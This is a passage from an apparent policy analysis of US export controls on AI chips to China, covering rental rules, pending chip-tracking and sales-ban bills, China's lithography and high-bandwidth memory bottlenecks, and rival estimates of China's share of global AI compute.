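A deliberate exception may be harder to police. Chips do not count towards the limit if they are used exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as one that chooses which videos to show a user, and the system does not generate text, images or other new content. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs recommender systems, but the same chips can also train a language model, and an inspector would have to see what software was running to tell the difference. Katten adds that the rule's introduction seems to contradict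 the exception, because it says operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

The licence policy is also vague. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and will review them case by case, but has not said what would count for or against approval. One clue is how it handled earlier applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all of them without acting on them.

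A court may also ask whether BIS has the authority to regulate a service. BIS argues that it is controlling the chips, which American law clearly allows. But WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it license remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and the Senate has not voted. IAPS warns that the House bill defines remote access broadly enough to cover software services, which could let BIS decide who may use an American AI model as well as who may rent chips.

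ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing capacity by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of China's rented computing power. The estimate covers only computing power, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in what Chinese models can do.

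The first reactions suggest that companies take the rule seriously. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Asian data centres began offering spare capacity to American customers, and that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But the price had already started to fall during October, so the rule cannot explain all of the decline.

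Nvidia itself had also begun to restrict rentals. According to Tom's Hardware, it told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. The instruction was verbal and applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. A large provider could comply and still rent far more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

### Tracking chips under the Chip Security Act

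Congress is considering a different approach to diversion, the Chip Security Act. According to Eastland, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad come with a way to track their location or monitor inventory.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A chip that does not reply may be broken, switched off or smuggled, and finding out which still requires a physical inspection.

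An inventory check compares the chips a company has bought with those it can show to an inspector. When Nvidia did such a check at Megaspeed's sites, it could not account for about 50,000 processors. Regular checks could reveal such gaps much sooner.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. But software that honest customers agree to run is easier to build than a mechanism that smugglers cannot disable, so the industry's concern about reliability remains reasonable.

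Tracking would do little about rentals, because a rented chip stays in the data centre where it is supposed to be.

### Limits on sales under the AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act has changed considerably since a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill, as introduced, would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Congress could then have blocked a licence by joint resolution. This would have been a weak check on a president who wanted the sale, because he could veto the resolution and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

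The later version bans some sales outright. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-quality chips to China and other countries of concern. Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, describe a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips and on remote access to them. They may have been describing different drafts. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the defence bill's final text, so the length of the ban was uncertain. Neither this act nor the Chip Security Act was law then.

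The White House added provisions against Chinese access through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the provisions stay in the final bill, they could give BIS clear legal authority over rentals, which its November rule may lack.

Nvidia has fought such laws before, successfully lobbying in 2025 against the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before they went to China. Huang called that bill "detrimental" to the United States. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, also sponsors the AI Overwatch Act. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and Banks asked why he had opposed a bill meant to ensure that.

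A sales ban would cost Nvidia little at first, since Trump already refuses to let China buy Blackwell chips and Nvidia has told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. Rentals matter more to its business. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Kress said other customers were waiting to buy the chips and the rule would not reduce total revenue. If she is right, the restrictions will cost Nvidia little as long as demand exceeds supply.

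## What China can manufacture under the restrictions

If Chinese factories could make enough AI chips, controls on sales, smuggling and rentals would matter much less. By late 2026 SMIC could make millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), but Chinese companies could make very little of the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of China's production of AI compute, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

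### Several exposures for one layer

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory then develops the coating and etches the pattern into the material beneath. An immersion DUV machine's limit of about 36 nanometres is too coarse for the finest wiring in a chip of the 7-nanometre generation, which has lines about 20 nanometres wide. The generation's name is not a measurement of the chip's features.

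SMIC divides the pattern between masks to print lines closer together than its machines can print in one exposure. The first mask carries every other line, which leaves enough space between the lines for the machine to print them. The factory etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps with a second mask. Another method uses one exposure to print coarse ridges. The factory covers the sides of each ridge with a thin film and removes the ridge, which leaves two thin walls. A second round turns the two walls into four. CXMT makes its memory without EUV by quadruple patterning, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

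Each extra round lowers the yield and occupies machines that could be processing another wafer. The Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield from this approach at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. An earlier comparison in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) put yields at 7 nanometres at less than 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC. Foundries keep their yields secret, so both comparisons are rough.

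If a finished wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 100 chips, each working chip costs $125 at an 80% yield and $250 at a 40% yield, not counting the cost of the extra exposures. Blablová and Rahman conclude that SMIC needs state support to cover costs like these.

A single yield figure also hides the effect of size, which matters a great deal for AI chips. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip has a 70% yield, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect density gives these yields for larger dies:

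| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| One of two dies in the Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| One of two dies in the Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| A die near the maximum printable size | 800 mm² | 12% |

Real yields can be better, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a processor and sell the rest. But the calculation explains why the Ascend 950, Huawei's new AI chip for 2026, has a lower total processing performance than the 910C it follows. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise the yield at SMIC, since TSMC had reportedly made many of the dies for the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire also sees the lower performance as a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume.

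Multi-patterning has probably not reached its physical limit, but each further step costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more. David Dai of the broker Bernstein goes further, telling the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

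### Machines and parts from abroad

Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Only some of them make advanced chips. ASML's older NXT:1980 machine is good enough for the 7-nanometre generation, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The report puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

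Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

China still buys most of its chipmaking equipment from abroad. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. CXMT relies on ASML for lithography and on Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for other steps. Patel and colleagues say Chinese toolmakers can buy vacuum parts from companies in countries without matching controls, such as Switzerland's VAT Group.

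Even stockpiled machines need servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict. According to an analysis Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027 but will then have trouble expanding and moving to newer generations.

### China's own lithography machines

China began producing its first domestically developed immersion DUV machines in 2026, moving from prototypes towards limited commercial use (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). A machine that prints a good wafer in a laboratory may still be too slow or unreliable for a factory that runs day and night. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that a Chinese DUV machine announced a few years earlier had caused a stir, but he had yet to hear of it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap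 with ASML remains wide*).

EUV is further off. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs's account of a Reuters investigation, reports that a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a guarded complex in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine fills almost a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip at the time of the report. The engineers used parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at auction. Their mirrors are still less accurate than Zeiss's. Beijing aims to produce working chips in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

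The EUV light source is a separate difficulty. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype that produces 15 watts. By the company's count, 90% of its components are made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. A weaker source exposes wafers more slowly, because every spot on the wafer needs a certain amount of light. ASML needed about 250 watts to make EUV practical for chip factories, so at 15 watts each exposure would take roughly 17 times as long.

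The experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, and suspect that the publicity is partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are useless. The Shenzhen insiders are more hopeful, but making a first working chip is much easier than volume production. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology at scale until about 2019. Even if the Shenzhen project meets its target, it is unlikely to change what SMIC can produce before 2030.

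### Why memory limits output more than processor dies

A finished AI chip needs both processor dies and HBM stacks, so an excess of one does not make up for a shortage of the other. The Ascend 910C has two dies and eight stacks, which gives a simple relation:

finished chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8), × packaging yield

Grunewald and Akula use a packaging yield of 70%, meaning that 70% of assembled chips work. Estimates of China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 range from about 2 million stacks (Patel and colleagues) to about 7 million (Grunewald and Akula).

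| | 2 million stacks | 7 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the memory allows | 250,000 | 875,000 |
| Dies needed for them | 500,000 | 1.75 million |
| Finished chips at 70% packaging yield | 175,000 | about 610,000 |

Patel and colleagues themselves get 250,000 to 300,000 chips from 2 million stacks, apparently because they do not subtract packaging losses. Grunewald and Akula give a figure of 7 million "dies", which could mean either complete stacks or the single layers inside them. Their result of about 600,000 chips follows only if they mean complete stacks.

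SMIC can easily make enough dies for either case. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. At a 40% yield, 1.75 million good dies would take about 4,600 wafers a month, or 8% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. At the 18% yield in the earlier table, they would take about 10,000 wafers a month, or a sixth of that capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory to match the available processor capacity.

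Beijing's requests in trade talks support this diagnosis. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

HBM is difficult to make partly because a stack fails if any one layer fails. As a hypothetical example, if each layer of an eight-layer stack had a 95% chance of being good and correctly bonded, 66% of the stacks would work. At 85% per layer, 27% would.

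CXMT's actual yields are around that lower figure. The company expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200, before the end of 2026. It expected a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. These figures come from two people familiar with the plans, cited in a Reuters report that The Standard published as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One of them said the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. According to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, the company had already begun small-scale production. Downing found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November.

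The shortage has started to push up prices. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose, and HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

CXMT is well funded. It raised 66.6 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026, and its third-quarter revenue rose more than sevenfold to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects its total capacity to reach as much as 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world's DRAM. But most of that capacity is for ordinary memory. To make more HBM, CXMT has to convert production lines that now earn record profits and discard most of the HBM stacks it makes until its yield improves.

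### Dies and memory bought before the restrictions took hold

Huawei's recent output is a poor guide to what China can make alone, because TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies during 2023 and 2024 that reached Huawei through intermediaries, including the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. Even if a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies, so the TSMC stock could in principle have covered both years of production. SMIC was also making dies, some of which were probably waiting for memory. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026.

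The memory was also foreign. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It subtracts about 1.5 million for 910Bs and 6.1 million for 910Cs, allowing for a packaging yield of 80%. That leaves 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled HBM used in 2025 would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

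### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI matches each Huawei chip with the memory that fits it and estimates how much of each memory is available. Its middle estimates for 2026 are:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
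| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total comes to 1.5 million chips, only 16% of which use Chinese HBM. Together they have the processing power of 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total processing power is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the processing power.

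Half of the total depends on Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory instead of HBM, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models. The chip handles the first stage of answering a request, processing the user's prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched, so memory speed matters less. The 950PR can read only 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, half the 910C's rate, so it is less useful for writing the answer. Huawei has not named the memory's maker, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably CXMT.

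The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the forecast. Epoch AI treats unusual rises in the revenue of two Taiwanese distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, as sales of restricted memory. It converts the extra revenue to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each and calls the result highly speculative. Without smuggled memory in 2026, the forecast total falls by only 80,000 chips, so the error would have to be very large to matter.

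For 2027 and 2028, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and slower memory. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. It also assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. On these assumptions, Huawei's output reaches the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's.

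Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the wafer figures only at the end of each year, and that it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. These assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They are reasonable for a factory expanding quickly, because most of its new capacity comes too late to contribute to that year's chips.

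The forecast also depends on the measure used. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model generates answers, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. But poor software lowers Huawei's effective share, since its chips usually achieve less of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's.

### The assumption behind the rival forecasts

McGuire published two forecasts in December 2025. In his middle case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. His aggressive case doubles both figures. In both cases, Huawei's share of compute is small and falling, because Nvidia's chips improve faster and Nvidia's production also grows.

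| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 2026 | 1 million chips | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | under 4% |
| McGuire, middle case | 2027 | 2 million chips | 1% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | 1 million H100e | 1% |
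| Epoch AI, ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | 11 million H100e | 11% |

McGuire's aggressive case may be less extreme than he intended. He assumed 800,000 chips for 2025, which he described as double the highest public estimates. But Patel and colleagues had already forecast 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, though some of these were the weaker 910B. If Huawei ships the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026, its total will be midway between McGuire's two cases.

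The forecasts disagree mainly about how much usable HBM Huawei can get. McGuire assumes a number of finished chips and does not calculate the memory they would need. Patel and colleagues do calculate it, and they expected production in 2026 to fall to 300,000 chips or fewer if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. Grunewald and Akula expected China to make several times as much HBM, enough for about 600,000 chips they considered comparable to the H100. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM implies about 960,000 stacks. Each of those stacks holds 24 gigabytes, 50% more than a stockpiled stack, but even allowing for that, the estimate is much closer to 2 million stacks than to 7 million.

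The news from CXMT in late 2026 supports the lower estimates. CXMT was about to start limited production of HBM3E at a yield of 20% to 30%, so it had probably made far fewer than 7 million good stacks that year, even counting older generations. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips may also be too high if Downing is right that no Chinese maker had reached volume production. Grunewald and Akula warned that their figure was highly uncertain.

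Some optimism about Chinese chips rests on comparing individual chips. In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said China was "very, very close", and Blablová and Rahman found some support for this in chip specifications. They found that the best Western chip was only three times as fast as the best Chinese one on 16-bit numbers, down from roughly ten times in 2018. But newer Nvidia chips gain much of their speed by working with 4-bit numbers, and on that measure Epoch AI finds a gap of nearly seven times, which it expects to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Neither ratio accounts for how many chips each company can make.

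A much larger Chinese memory industry would increase China's output of AI chips, but slowly. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China produces 2 million DRAM wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, which is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### When memory stops being the main limit

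Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much processing power. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia nearly 200 times the total processing power that Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the difference in processing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. As Chinese memory production improves, the weakness of SMIC's processors will therefore account for more of the gap.

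Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another to fit more transistors into the same area. It needs no EUV machine, and the export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Chinese companies have long experience in packaging, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in a similar way.

Stacking makes the yield problem worse, however, because both dies have to work. At the 70% yield that Epoch AI assumes for a phone chip, about half of all two-die stacks would work, even if the bonding never failed. At the 12% yield it calculates for an 800 mm² die, only 1% to 2% would. Factories can avoid wasting good dies on bad stacks by testing the dies before joining them, but they still have to make many dies for each one they can use. Huawei is starting with phones in 2026 and does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030. Nvidia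 is expected to stack its own, much denser dies in 2028.

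## How national computing capacity has changed

Huawei's output is only one source of China's computing capacity. The stock of AI chips in a country also grows through legal imports and diversion, and shrinks as chips fail or their owners replace them:

capacity in a country = legal imports + diverted chips + domestic output − retired chips

Domestic output here means the chips that stay in the country. Computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad should be counted separately, because the owner or a foreign government can cut off access.

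### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

If Oracle, an American company, installs processors in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance, a Chinese company, the processors count toward Malaysia's computing capacity by location, the United States' by owner and China's by user.

Epoch AI counts compute by owner and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them, so OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no compute of their own in its data, although they use a great deal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts by location. It reports that about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, and notes that many of these systems are open to remote users elsewhere.

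### The main estimates of China's share

The lowest estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute is based on chip ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies. Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from the revenue that Nvidia and other suppliers report, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The Chinese total includes Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese customers bought legally, but excludes smuggled and rented chips.

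In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second set of figures, based on customs records and domestic production data. They show that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own production. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports that the data run to June 2026 and that China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was much weaker than the average elsewhere. Chinese customs records probably include some smuggled chips.

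ChinaTalk made a broader count in April 2026. Its median estimates were 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1.03 million rented abroad, totaling 2.8 million. Its 90% range for the total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, matches the sums of the low ends and the high ends of the four separate ranges. The total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the true 90% range is probably narrower if the four ranges are sound.

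A companion article by ChinaTalk estimates how many chips China needs for its AI workloads. It estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Because chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, these services require about 431,000 H100 equivalents. The article also estimates that training takes 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year, scaling up from the hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 full-capacity hours, training requires another 128,000.

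ChinaTalk estimates that China's chips in operation amount to about 558,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It assumes that these are only 20% of the chips China has acquired, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. The total would be 5.6 million if 10% were in operation and 1.9 million if 30% were.

ChinaTalk's supply-side and demand-side totals are nearly identical, and were compared only after both were finished, but their agreement is weak evidence for 2.8 million H100e because the demand-side calculation seems to allow for idle chips twice. It treats 558,000 H100e as 20% of the fleet. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, yet the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. Averaged over the year, training keeps only about 34,000 H100e busy,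 and serving users takes another 237,000. If that combined 271,000 were 20% of the fleet, the fleet would be about 1.4 million. The supply-side count therefore deserves more weight.

### Reconciling the totals

Most of the disagreement between the estimates disappears when each total includes the same components. The table below starts from ChinaTalk's figures but uses Epoch AI's median for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, because that study is more recent and more detailed. The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, plus 0.2 million from the smaller Chinese designers.

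| Component, end of 2025 | H100e | Running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported Nvidia and AMD chips | 460,000 | 0.46 million | 2.3% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 | 1.36 million | 6.7% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 2.02 million | 10.0% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 3.05 million | 15.1% |

The second row corresponds to Epoch AI's ownership share of just over 5%, but it does not independently confirm that share, because ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from Epoch AI. The fourth row, which counts everything physically in China, matches the 10% in the customs data. It also fits Epoch AI's statement that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. With ChinaTalk's lower figure for smuggling, the last two totals would be 1.8 million and 2.8 million. With the 670,000 rented H100e that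 King considers likely, the final total would be 2.7 million.

A rough projection suggests that the match at 10% is not a coincidence, even though the customs data run six months longer than the table. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, it reached about 32 million H100e by mid-2026. China would have added 440,000 from Huawei (half of Epoch AI's forecast for the year), about 110,000 from other Chinese designers, and 240,000 from smuggling at the 2025 rate. That would bring the total in China to 2.8 million, or 9% of the world's.

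ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress has a higher estimate for October 2026 of 4.6 million H100e, of which 1 million is rented, leaving 3.6 million in China. Carrying the same projection to the end of September gives 3.2 million, which is reasonably close given the uncertainty about smuggling. The institute expects China's total, including rentals, to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips.

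An official Chinese figure for the country's AI compute is on the low side. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, pointed out by a reader of ChinaTalk's estimate, put the total at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is a million billion operations a second, about the rate of one H100 on 16-bit numbers. If the officials were counting 16-bit operations, their figure equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, which is what one would expect if the count missed some smuggled chips.

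These totals include retired chips, which probably makes little difference so far because most of the stock is new. The A100s and A800s that China bought legally between 2020 and 2023 amount to about 100,000 H100e, so if all of them had been retired, China's total would be 5% lower. Failures among newer smuggled chips are harder to estimate because Nvidia does not service them.

The choice of measure could affect policy directly. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a proposal by John Moolenaar to set chip thresholds that would keep China's total compute below 10% of America's. Measured by ownership, China is already under that limit, at about 8% of what the five big American cloud and internet companies hold. Measured by customs data, it is over the limit, at about 14%. Counting rented chips as Chinese would put it at about 20%.

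### The trend before and after October 2022

China's share of the world's AI compute was falling before the controls began. The following shares are based on the capacity of known AI supercomputers by location, as given in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. Both intervals are 33 months long.

| Location | January 2020 | October 2022 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
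| United States | 40% | 51% | 69% |
| China | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| European Union | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Rest of the world | 16% | 10% | 10% |

In the first interval, before the controls, American computing capacity grew about tenfold and Chinese capacity sixfold. In the second, under the controls, American capacity grew nineteenfold and Chinese capacity eightfold. China's growth therefore accelerated, but American growth accelerated much more.

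China's share of computing capacity fluctuated, reaching 48% in April 2021, falling to 14% by the end of 2023 and climbing back to 28% in July 2024 before declining again. These figures show the direction of change more reliably than its size, because the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so one large Chinese system can move the share by several points. The Federal Reserve also treats its figures for China as lower bounds.

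America's allies have not gained the share that China lost. The EU's share fell by half after October 2022, although its members could buy chips far more easily than China could. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing countries, now play marginal roles in AI. In the customs data, all countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18%. One reason is that American companies own so much of the total. According to Epoch AI, the five largest held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

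The Federal Reserve groups the Gulf states with the rest of the world, but their share of computing capacity appears small. Licences that Washington approved in November 2025 allow G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to obtain chips equivalent to at least 160,000 H100s in total, about 0.5% of the estimated world stock in mid-2026. Other companies also operate chips in the Gulf, so the region's true share is somewhat higher.

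Planned capacity looks quite different. Of the cluster capacity outside China that companies had announced for completion by 2030, 43% was to be in countries other than the United States and the EU, and only 3% in the EU. The five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi may account for much of the 43%. Announced data centres may not be built, though, and many of these had no date.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

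The number of chips in one place matters for training large models, and national totals do not measure it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100 equivalents. This figure comes mostly from satellite images. Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment on each building, calculates how much heat it can remove, and infers how much electricity the chips inside can use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the research, reports that this method gave a power capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in operation. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the cooling estimate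 is plausible. The number of chips is less certain because Epoch AI has to infer it from Huawei's sales. It estimates about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

Builders began clearing the site in October 2023, and the first building began operating in June 2025 with computing capacity equivalent to 19,000 H100 chips. By August 2026 the site had four times that capacity. Epoch AI expects it to reach the equivalent of 104,000 H100s by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

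Horinger has 7 per cent as much compute as Colossus 2, which implies that the American site has about 1.2 million H100e, more than half as much as all of China had at the end of 2025. Comparing the two data centres overstates the gap between the countries, because Colossus 2 has 14 times as much compute as Horinger, while the United States has about seven times as much as China. Horinger holds only a small part of China's chips, and none of the Nvidia processors that Chinese developers generally prefer.

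China's plentiful electricity does not make up for its shortage of computing capacity. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of energy as Huawei's, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Xataka. With the same power supply, a Chinese data centre using Huawei chips would therefore have about 40% of the compute of an American one using Nvidia's, provided Huawei could make enough chips to fill it.

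### What China might have had without the controls

A simple way to estimate the controls' effect is to ask what would have happened if China had kept its old share of Nvidia's sales. In November 2023 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that China and a few other destinations covered by new US rules had provided about 20–25% of data-centre revenue in recent quarters. Nvidia was selling the H800 to China at the time, so the 2022 controls had not yet reduced demand much.

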